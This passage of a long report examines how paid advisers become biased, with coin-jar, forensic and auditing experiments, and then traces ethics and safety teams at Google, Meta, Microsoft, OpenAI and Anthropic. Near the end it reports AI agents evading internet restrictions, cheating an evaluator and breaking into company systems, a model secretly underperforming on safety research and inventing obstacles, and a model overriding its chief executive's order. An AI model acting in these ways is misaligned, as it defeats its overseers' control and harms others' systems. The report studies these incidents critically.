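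This last result is tentative but relevant to ethics advice. A company's ethicist might reach the same verdict as an independent one but give the company a more useful list of reasons, and anyone who compared only their verdicts would miss the difference.

None of these later experiments paid participants a professional fee. They tested the effect of loyalty to a client more than the effect of money, so their failure to find an effect doesn't show that a real contract would have none.

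### Disclosure and the coin jar

Bioethics journals rely mainly on disclosure to deal with authors' conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used a guessing game to test the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. One player guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. The researchers randomly varied how they paid the adviser and what the guesser knew about it. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice somewhat,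 but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate partly to offset the scepticism they expect, as Fossett noted, and partly because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The same researchers found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

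Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that feedback, penalties and professional norms seem to reduce the harm in some of these experiments. They are unpersuaded because they think the favourable experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped run the original experiment, so he has a reason to defend it, but the criticism is plausible because few real advisers know that their advice is false.

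In Deck and Tracy's experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers with reputations to protect gave clients information about jars of coins. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition would help less where the client wants a favourable answer, as the Gujarat factories did.

The coin game is more like publishing an article than consulting privately. Readers of an article depend on an author whose interests may differ from theirs, and they can at least learn about the author's funding from a disclosure statement. A company that hires an ethicist already knows who is paying. The patients who may be harmed usually never see the advice, so disclosing the conflict to the company does not help them.

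### What carries over to ethicists

Nobody can check a moral recommendation the way engineers could re-measure the pollution in Gujarat or the researchers could count the coins in the jar. But the forensic experiment showed bias without establishing how dangerous any offender really was, because randomly chosen groups read the same files and gave different scores.

The same design would work for ethics. Researchers could send the plan for a disputed drug trial to many bioethicists and randomly tell each one that the client was the manufacturer, a patients' group or a regulator. These three groups would receive the same fee, and a fourth would work unpaid to help separate the effect of money from that of having a client. The researchers would compare how many in each group approved the trial, what conditions they set and which objections they mentioned. If the effect were as large as the one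 Sauerland and colleagues found (0.47 standard deviations), about 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. That number is realistic, given the size of earlier surveys of bioethicists.

The hard part would be making the job believable. Marcus Boccaccini, who helped run the forensic experiment, told Pacific Standard that its participants would probably never trust the researchers again. Bioethicists might also object to the deception on principle.

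The lack of a right answer makes ethicists' bias harder to detect, but not necessarily larger than auditors'. One reason to expect a larger bias is that the forensic experts differed more on the test that left more to their judgement. But the German participants also had plenty of room for judgement, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Bioethicists who have already published a view on a question may find it embarrassing to change it for a client, while others may not have thought about the question before a company asks.

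### Which reforms the experiments support

The Gujarat results support a package in which somebody other than the client chooses the expert, the money comes from a common fund, and a second expert checks some of the work. For ethics advice, companies could pay into a fund run by an independent body, which would draw advisers at random from a list of qualified people. This would stop companies from choosing sympathetic advisers and remove the advisers' hope of repeat business. But somebody would have to make sure the list itself was not full of people sympathetic to the companies.

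Random assignment is probably not enough without the common fund, because the forensic experts tended to favour their side even though they had not chosen it. An ethicist assigned to a company by lottery might likewise come to see the company as a client, so the contract should make clear that the ethicist works for the independent body.

Checks would need more adjustment. A second ethicist could review the same documents without seeing the first one's advice, but a disagreement between them would not show who was wrong. Paying a bonus for agreement, as in Gujarat, would be a mistake because it would reward advisers for giving the most conventional answer. A large number of checks could still show whether advisers who often work for industry are consistently more lenient than their colleagues.

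The package suits review boards better. A central body could assign each study to a board at random, which would stop sponsors from choosing an agreeable one. It could also check boards with the mock proposals that GAO suggested, since a board that missed a planted danger would have made a real error. Random assignment could be inefficient if few boards understood a specialised trial, but the body could choose randomly among those that did.

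These experiments give much less support to disclosure alone. The laboratory results conflict, and none of the experiments tested whether disclosure changes what bioethicists recommend. Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar experiment, said in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that it would be better to look at eliminating conflicts rather than only disclosing them.

These experiments also did not test codes of conduct, since none compared experts who had one with experts who did not. The forensic experts already had a duty to be impartial, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, yet some still favoured their side, though they might have been more biased without that duty.

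Rasmussen's proposal to limit how long an ethicist can work for one company has a similar problem. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite a three-year limit for auditors. This fits the objection that an adviser would still want to please the next client.

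## Ethics and safety teams inside AI companies

AI companies employ two groups to look for harm from their products. An ethics team works on social and moral effects, such as whether a hiring tool rates women lower than equally qualified men. A safety team tries to stop the model from behaving in dangerous or unintended ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the computers on which engineers test it. The two groups usually have different training and managers, and a company can shrink one while enlarging the other.

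Researchers have interviewed many ethics staff about their daily work, but most of what outsiders know about safety teams comes from news reports, resignation letters and company statements, which overrepresent conflict. A resignation in protest can reach millions of people in a day, but a team that persuades a manager to drop a harmful feature usually tells nobody, because the feature was secret and nothing went wrong. The number of departures therefore can't show how often these teams succeed.

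### What ethics staff told researchers

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied "ethics owners", their name for employees responsible for ethics across a company. They did fieldwork in the industry and interviewed 17 people from well-known technology firms with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in the 2016 American election. One woman at a software company spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising the industry, which suggests that her employer wanted more than praise from her.

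Metcalf and colleagues still thought the industry's older beliefs could absorb this work. They named three: meritocracy (clever engineers can judge what is right), technological solutionism (technology can fix social problems) and market fundamentalism (a company can do only what the market rewards). One interviewee said ethics never earns a company money but can save it a great deal. A company that thinks this way will pay for ethics work that prevents scandals and lawsuits, but has little reason to pay for the rest.

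Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 had experience of ethics work. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Interviewees described decoupling between company policies and what product teams did. Colleagues were mostly friendly, but managers set launch dates to meet investors' expectations, and ethics staff had no authority to delay a launch. Companies also judged employees by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefit of preventing harm was hard to express that way.

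Frequent reorganisations made things worse because ethics staff relied on personal relationships with engineers, and each reshuffle broke some of them. One intern had three bosses in three months. Academics had publicly criticised one large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up.

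The job could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a launch one day and would have no protection. Some staff did get products changed, so the study doesn't support the view that the teams were only for show. They usually did this by finding a sympathetic manager or presenting an ethical problem as a quality problem, and the results depended on who happened to be involved.

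*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then, some companies had more formal procedures. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to complete an ethics review before release, as they did for privacy and security. This gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, but they still found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. One scientist, brought in before a major launch at a company with well-defined procedures, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

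Three arguments tended to persuade product teams to make a change: that a law required it, that it would improve the product, or that the company was already in a public crisis. Other changes usually had to wait. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a change carried no legal risk and made the product perform worse, there was "just virtually no way" to get it done. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version a company can release.

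Staff sometimes won part of a dispute. One team wanted to restrict several kinds of sensitive requests and answers in a new generative AI product. The product managers refused to limit a feature they thought would sell, but accepted the stricter advice for other parts of the system. Several interviewees also thought product managers should make the final decision, because they had to weigh cost and usefulness as well as harm. Staff therefore do not always resent their lack of authority, though those who have worked without it for years may have learned to accept it.

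*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this research, covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Companies had created more specialised jobs, and many now routinely tested for unfairness. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups found it especially hard to spare the time.

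Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Neither fact seems to have made the review lenient, since its conclusions are unflattering to the industry. The weakness is in the studies it covers, of which 106 out of 161 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show what frustrates staff, but an ethics specialist may overestimate how much a product would have improved with more ethics work. More jobs and more testing are also signs of activity and don't show whether products now harm fewer people.

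A small study suggests that better procedures alone may not help much. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI, or "RAI". The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed two people who ran the programme and three data scientists. They found a more pressing problem, which was resistance from the people who were supposed to use the checklists. Five interviews at one organisation can't show how common this is, although the researchers had heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

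Most of this research is about subjects such as fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. It includes little about the safety teams at the few companies that build the most powerful models.

### Google's council and its Ethical AI team

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. They included academics, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One of the academics resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

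Google's defenders could say that it tried to include a range of political views and that its own staff made this impossible. Critics replied that the council had no power, since it was due to meet only four times that year and could not veto a project. The council never gave any advice, so the episode doesn't show how Google would have treated such advice.

A more serious dispute involved Google's internal Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind later chatbots. It discussed the energy the models use, the prejudices they pick up from internet text and the danger that readers will mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would arrange a date to leave unless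 Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had reviewed the paper and why they objected.

Google refused Gebru's conditions in December 2020 and ended her employment at once, calling this a resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she and her co-authors had allowed too little time for review. Gebru's supporters answered that Google did not normally hold papers to this standard and had a commercial interest in the technology. An academic conference published the paper in March 2021 after its own peer review, which makes it hard to believe that the paper's quality was the whole explanation.

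Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, so she may have broken the rules while doing something her supporters thought justified. Google later changed how it reviewed research on sensitive topics, and a new leader, Marian Croak, announced plans to double its responsible AI staff to 200. Even so, many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's experience as proof that the work was dangerous for employees from marginalised groups.

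### Cuts at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Technology companies closed several ethics teams in 2022 and 2023, when the industry was cutting costs and then hurrying to compete with ChatGPT.

| Team | What the company did | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Broke up a group of about two dozen engineers and ethicists in September 2022 | Most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
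| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Laid off nearly the whole team in November 2022 | Elon Musk, the new owner, said Twitter was losing over $4 million a day |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Laid off the last seven members in March 2023 | Its Office of Responsible AI remained, and more people in product groups now did this work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Broke up the team in November 2023 and moved most members to generative AI | They would continue to support responsible development |

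Ethics teams were cut much more heavily than average, but thousands of other people lost their jobs in the same months, so the cuts don't prove that companies wanted to silence critics. Twitter dismissed about half its workforce of 7,500 and nearly all of its ethics team. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs, under 5% of its total, when it closed Ethics and Society, which had employed about 30 people in 2020. Former members said their job had been to turn the company's principles into product changes, and that executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers as fast as possible. Microsoft could reasonably argue that ethics specialists are more useful inside product groups than in a separate team, but specialists may find it harder to criticise a product when its manager writes their performance review.

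Twitter's ethics team had one of the clearest successes on record. In 2021 it tested the software that cropped photographs for display and found that it favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter published the results and largely stopped using the software. This was an easier decision than dropping a profitable product, because the differences were fairly small and showing whole photographs cost the company little. The team still got a fault disclosed and fixed, but eighteen months later it had almost disappeared.

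### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. The company promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that point, over the next four years. Safety teams need computing power to run experiments on large models, and this promise was unusually precise.

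Both leaders left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI was gradually hollowing out its safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Leike publicly criticised the company for spending too little effort on security, monitoring and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). OpenAI broke up the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were willing to delay releasing models that had not met their safety standard.

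Later that month, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI had not specified how much of the total the team would get in its first year, so it could have delivered most of it later. But after ten months, it closed the team it had made the promise to. Outsiders had no usage figures to check either side's account against.

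OpenAI soon announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on important safety decisions. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead it. This drew criticism because the committee was supposed to judge decisions Altman was responsible for. Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair, and OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a release. None of the ethics staff in the interview studies had that much power, but the committee reports to a company board and outsiders seldom see its deliberations.

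More safety staff left during 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of highly capable AI had gone. He described a "chilling effect" on research about those risks and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what staff could publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, and some may have had ordinary reasons, such as a better offer.

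Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for such systems, resigned in October 2024. He complained of growing limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024), and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he left the industry. His farewell post did not attack OpenAI and listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts. He left on good terms and less dramatically than Leike, but his complaint about publishing supports Kokotajlo's.

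In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. This could mean that the agreements had kept the signatories from saying more, or that they had general worries and no particular scandal to report. Platformer described the letter as part of a longer history at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards and later came into conflict with them.

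The Preparedness team, which tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, also kept changing leaders. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a former senior employee who said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Another leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000.

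Many of the people who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Several of its senior researchers had founded Anthropic in 2020 and 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety, and Leike went there in 2024. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers moving to Anthropic. Their departure probably left OpenAI with fewer internal critics, but it also gave them more influence at a competitor.

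Selection effects also shape who joins these companies. People interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that "deep believers" in the technology often leave universities to join the leading companies. The views of a company's safety staff are therefore a poor guide to what experts in general think.

### Mergers, resignations and firings in 2026

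In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated the departures together as a warning about risk, but the two researchers had different complaints. Advertising in a product people confide in is closer to the concerns of an ethics team, whereas Sharma's research was on safety. OpenAI also closed its small Mission Alignment team that month and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

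In July, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, OpenAI put its safety teams and its researchers under one executive, Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, said this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader. A merger could help safety staff, since the ethics staff in the interview studies had more success when product teams consulted them early. It also makes one executive responsible for both the speed of research and the people who might want to slow it down.

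In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after an incident in the company's internal tests came to light. Between May and July, AI agents in those tests got around restrictions on their internet access and cheated an evaluator. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), they also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

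OpenAI denied a newspaper's report about its preparedness team. Constantin (2026) had repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's reply and an apology. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Separate senior researchers now handle biological risks and cyberattacks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI says these researchers all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and still form a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now sees all the risks together. To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need to know whether anyone still writes one overall assessment before a release, and who reads it.

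Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and not on a safety team. His departure therefore suggests that the worry had spread to the people who make the systems more powerful.

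Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also noted that, unlike in earlier cases, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. *Who Can Say No?* records that Hubinger stayed at the company. Anthropic evidently tolerates some very damaging statements from its own safety staff. Critics could answer that this is easy as long as the statements don't stop the company from building its next model.

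Anthropic had earlier made a firmer promise, to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, but the Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that it had removed this pledge. Safety staff lost a written commitment that they could have quoted to their managers. The company's defenders argue that stopping alone would only hand the lead to less careful competitors. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge.

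In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the company's account and the researchers'. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

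*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and that OpenAI answered with a staff memo and a public statement. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. The researchers may have broken a rule in good faith while trying to help an investigator, in which case both accounts would be partly right. Because OpenAI did not give details, other employees can't easily tell what they may safely say to an outside evaluator, and they will probably say less.

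*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, including on whether they encourage staff to speak up. OpenAI got 25% on this measure because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Anthropic was among the strongest, and xAI scored 75% for promising to protect staff who reported problems. The scores cover only written policies, so a company that scored well may still punish critics.

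### The hiring of philosophers

AI companies have also been hiring philosophers, and the press began to notice in 2026. In June, *The Guardian* profiled Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who had worked at Google DeepMind for years and was the lead author of a long 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants. Google DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who studies whether machines could be conscious, with the job title "Philosopher". At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads work on the character of the company's model, Claude. She was the main author of a document published in January 2026 that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have.

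These jobs don't clearly belong to either an ethics team or a safety team. The ethics staff in the interview studies mostly examined products that others had designed, whereas a philosopher who helps write a model's values is helping to design the product. This could give one person a lot of influence, because the model will apply those values in millions of conversations. But the company is asking that person what values the model should have, not whether to build it, how fast, or for which customers. No one seems to have studied whether the philosophers can raise those questions too, or what happens when they do.

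### Signs that safety staff have influence

Some of the best evidence of influence comes from unflattering results that companies publish about themselves. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched programming tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

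The result is embarrassing for OpenAI. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap, so the problem was new. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it, and the company did not find the exact cause. The drop seemed to be linked to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing such tasks would arguably have been right. A company that allowed only good news would not have published this, especially not a month after the dispute over the three firings. Still, the report criticises a model and its training methods, and it is less clear that OpenAI's staff could publish a similar report about a decision by its executives.

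Outside scrutiny has also increased. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry should slow the improvement of its most advanced models. He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, and the researchers OpenAI fired in October urged the company to keep it. The timing suggests that public pressure from staff contributed to Amodei's announcement, but he may already have been planning it.

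Amodei (November 2026) announced a more demanding step on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement doesn't show whether safety staff asked for these measures or for stronger ones.

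In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, about 5–7% of the length of the delay. The figure is probably so low partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and rival companies have not stopped. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff achieve with the extra time. If they fix a serious security weakness in those six weeks, the delay will have been worth much more than three days.

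Anthropic's structure also gives some power to people who do not profit from its shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangements in the company's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

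Ordinary investors will therefore have almost no way to force Anthropic to drop a safety measure that costs them money. The trust could, in principle, replace directors who ignored the company's safety staff, which no ethics or safety team can do. But trustees choose directors and do not approve models, so they would normally act only after a decision had gone wrong, and they would need someone inside the company to tell them about it. Their power has no end date but can be amended. The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces what they stand to gain personally. They can keep their votes when they do, so the safety staff will still depend mainly on whether the founders listen to them.

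## What the bioethics record predicts for AI companies

Several writers have compared AI ethics with bioethics, but they disagree about whether bioethics is a warning or a model. Their essays contain arguments and examples but almost no data, so they are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for proving that AI companies will follow the same path.

### Critics and defenders

The philosopher Mich Ciurria takes the harshest view in *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (Biopolitical Philosophy). Ciurria thinks rich people have long used bioethicists to legitimise projects they had already chosen. Ciurria argues that AI companies now hire ethicists to approve products, refuse any change that would require time or money, and dismiss those who point out serious risks. Ciurria's main example is Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google.

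That case shows a company acting against an unwelcome paper. But Twitter's ethics team got a faulty product changed, and ethics staff elsewhere told interviewers about smaller successes. These things would not happen if companies hired ethicists only to approve things. Ciurria also cites a test in which Anthropic's model, Claude, ignored an order from the company's chief executive and warned outside researchers about a security risk. The researchers called this a flaw, which Ciurria takes as proof that companies value obedience over ethics. But the researchers may have had another reason to worry, because a model that overrides people when it is right may also do so when it is wrong.

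H. Mustafa Akyol's essay in *Your Sunday Read* (The Philosopher, 2026) is more cautious. Akyol distinguishes thinkers, who ask whether a framework is justified, from "hinkers", who help apply it. Companies find the second kind of work easier to reward, so a philosopher who spends every day on audits and principles may gradually stop asking who chose the principles. Akyol calls this a risk assessment and accuses nobody. The distinction is less clear for people who write a model's values, because they have to decide which values to include.

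Akyol also responds to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposes that philosophers work for a university and an AI company at the same time, keeping their university chair and their right to publish and dissent. This would protect a critic's income, much as tenure protected Carl Elliott's. Akyol replies that a secure salary doesn't stop daily work from changing which questions seem worth asking.

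Matthew Gaudet, who teaches engineering students at Santa Clara University, argues in AI and Faith's *What Can Bioethics Teach AI Ethics?* that bioethics succeeded in making ethical reflection a normal part of medicine within a couple of decades. He wonders whether AI ethics needs a central institution like the Hastings Center. Ethics committees did spread through American hospitals, but review boards got their power to stop research from federal law, so the history supports passing a law at least as much as founding a new institution.

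*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the most detailed defence of working inside an AI company. In it, Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained a decision to leave a charitable funder and help design Claude's values. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at over 10%, and thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. But AI companies are unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and Carlsmith thought the world would be worse off without Anthropic.

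Carlsmith added that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, working there could still be right for someone whose own work helped. But hundreds of employees can each reason this way, and each may be right about their own contribution while together they make a dangerous company stronger and more trusted. Carlsmith recognised part of this problem, listing the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic and the risk of seeming to endorse the company as arguments against working there.

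### Telling a working ethics office from a symbolic one

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have proposed a test for whether an ethics office is symbolic, meaning that a company advertises it but it changes nothing. They borrow a 1971 theory of power inside organisations, which holds that an office has power if it helps the company deal with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and does work that other departments depend on. Closing such an office would seriously disrupt the company.

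An outsider can ask whether a company's ethics or safety office can refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments follow its requirements. They can also ask how large the office's budget is compared with that of the people it oversees, and when the company can dismiss the office's members.

Some AI teams do badly on this test. Microsoft kept releasing products after it laid off its Ethics and Society team, and OpenAI kept releasing models after it disbanded its Superalignment team. The teams' work may still have been useful. Colleagues could have taken it over, or the harm from losing it could take years to appear. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does better in principle because it can delay a release.

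An office can be powerful without using good judgement. A university's compliance office has power because federal research money could stop without it, but Sarah Babb found that such offices had strong reasons to focus on records and speed. The Georgia Tech researchers accept that a powerful office may have too few staff, apply its principles only when convenient, or help managers hide misconduct.

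They also argue that if a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer questions about it, outsiders have reason to suspect ethics washing. The suspicion is reasonable, but a refusal to answer is weak evidence. Many people declined to talk to Ali and colleagues because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and a company's lawyers may give the same advice whether or not its ethics office works.

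### Hiring and keeping people

The bioethics record supports five predictions about AI companies, some much better than others. The first is that a company will bias its ethics and safety advice mainly through whom it hires and keeps, and less by paying people to change their minds. This can happen even if every adviser is honest.

There is fairly good evidence that selection happens, including Neal's survey of forensic psychologists and Eli Lilly's decision to stop funding a centre that had criticised it. The evidence that selection matters more than payment is weak, because forensic experts whom researchers randomly assigned to a side also changed their scores, and nobody has measured both effects in the same group.

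Many of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers moved to Anthropic, as this prediction would suggest. But Anthropic has also kept people who don't think its work is safe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning. Hubinger and Carlsmith are both very worried about the technology but chose to work at Anthropic. A survey about only the size of the risk could therefore miss the selection effect, so it should also cover whether a responsible company would keep building.

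Researchers could test the prediction on people who, like Carlsmith, published their views before an AI company hired them. They could match these people with similar writers who never joined a company, remove the names from the texts, and compare what both groups wrote before and after the hiring. If the future employees already favoured continued development more than the others did, that would suggest selection. If they moved in that direction only after joining, the job would be a more likely cause, although they might also have learned something from inside. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but would not promise never to move closer to colleagues' opinions.

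### How to build, but seldom whether to

The second prediction is that companies will ask ethics and safety staff how to build a system, but seldom whether to build it. Managers can use advice on how to build it, but staff who keep asking whether to build it threaten the company's plans.

The evidence includes John Evans's history of the genetic engineering debate, Advanced Cell Technology's ethics rules and the federal limit on what review boards may weigh. These are observations, not experiments, but they come from quite different settings.

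Something similar happened when the European Commission asked an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI. A draft included "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should develop, but the final version, published in 2019, left them out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, later complained publicly about the omission. The experts were advising a public body, so a debate can narrow this way even when the participants don't work for the company whose product they are discussing.

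The known assignments of ethicists inside companies mostly fit what the bioethics record predicts. OpenAI's only full-time ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, left at the end of July 2026 after about a year. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*, lists her main subjects as ethical methods for developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. OpenAI praised her work but said it would no longer have a single chief ethicist. The article attributes her departure to commercial pressure, which is plausible, but a list of her duties can't establish that. Tencent, whose research institute published the article, also competes with OpenAI.

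OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mentioned "hundreds of moral philosophers" in connection with the rules for how ChatGPT should behave. According to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, he claimed to have employed them, while Akyol writes that OpenAI consulted them. Consultation seems far more likely, because the company had only one full-time ethicist.

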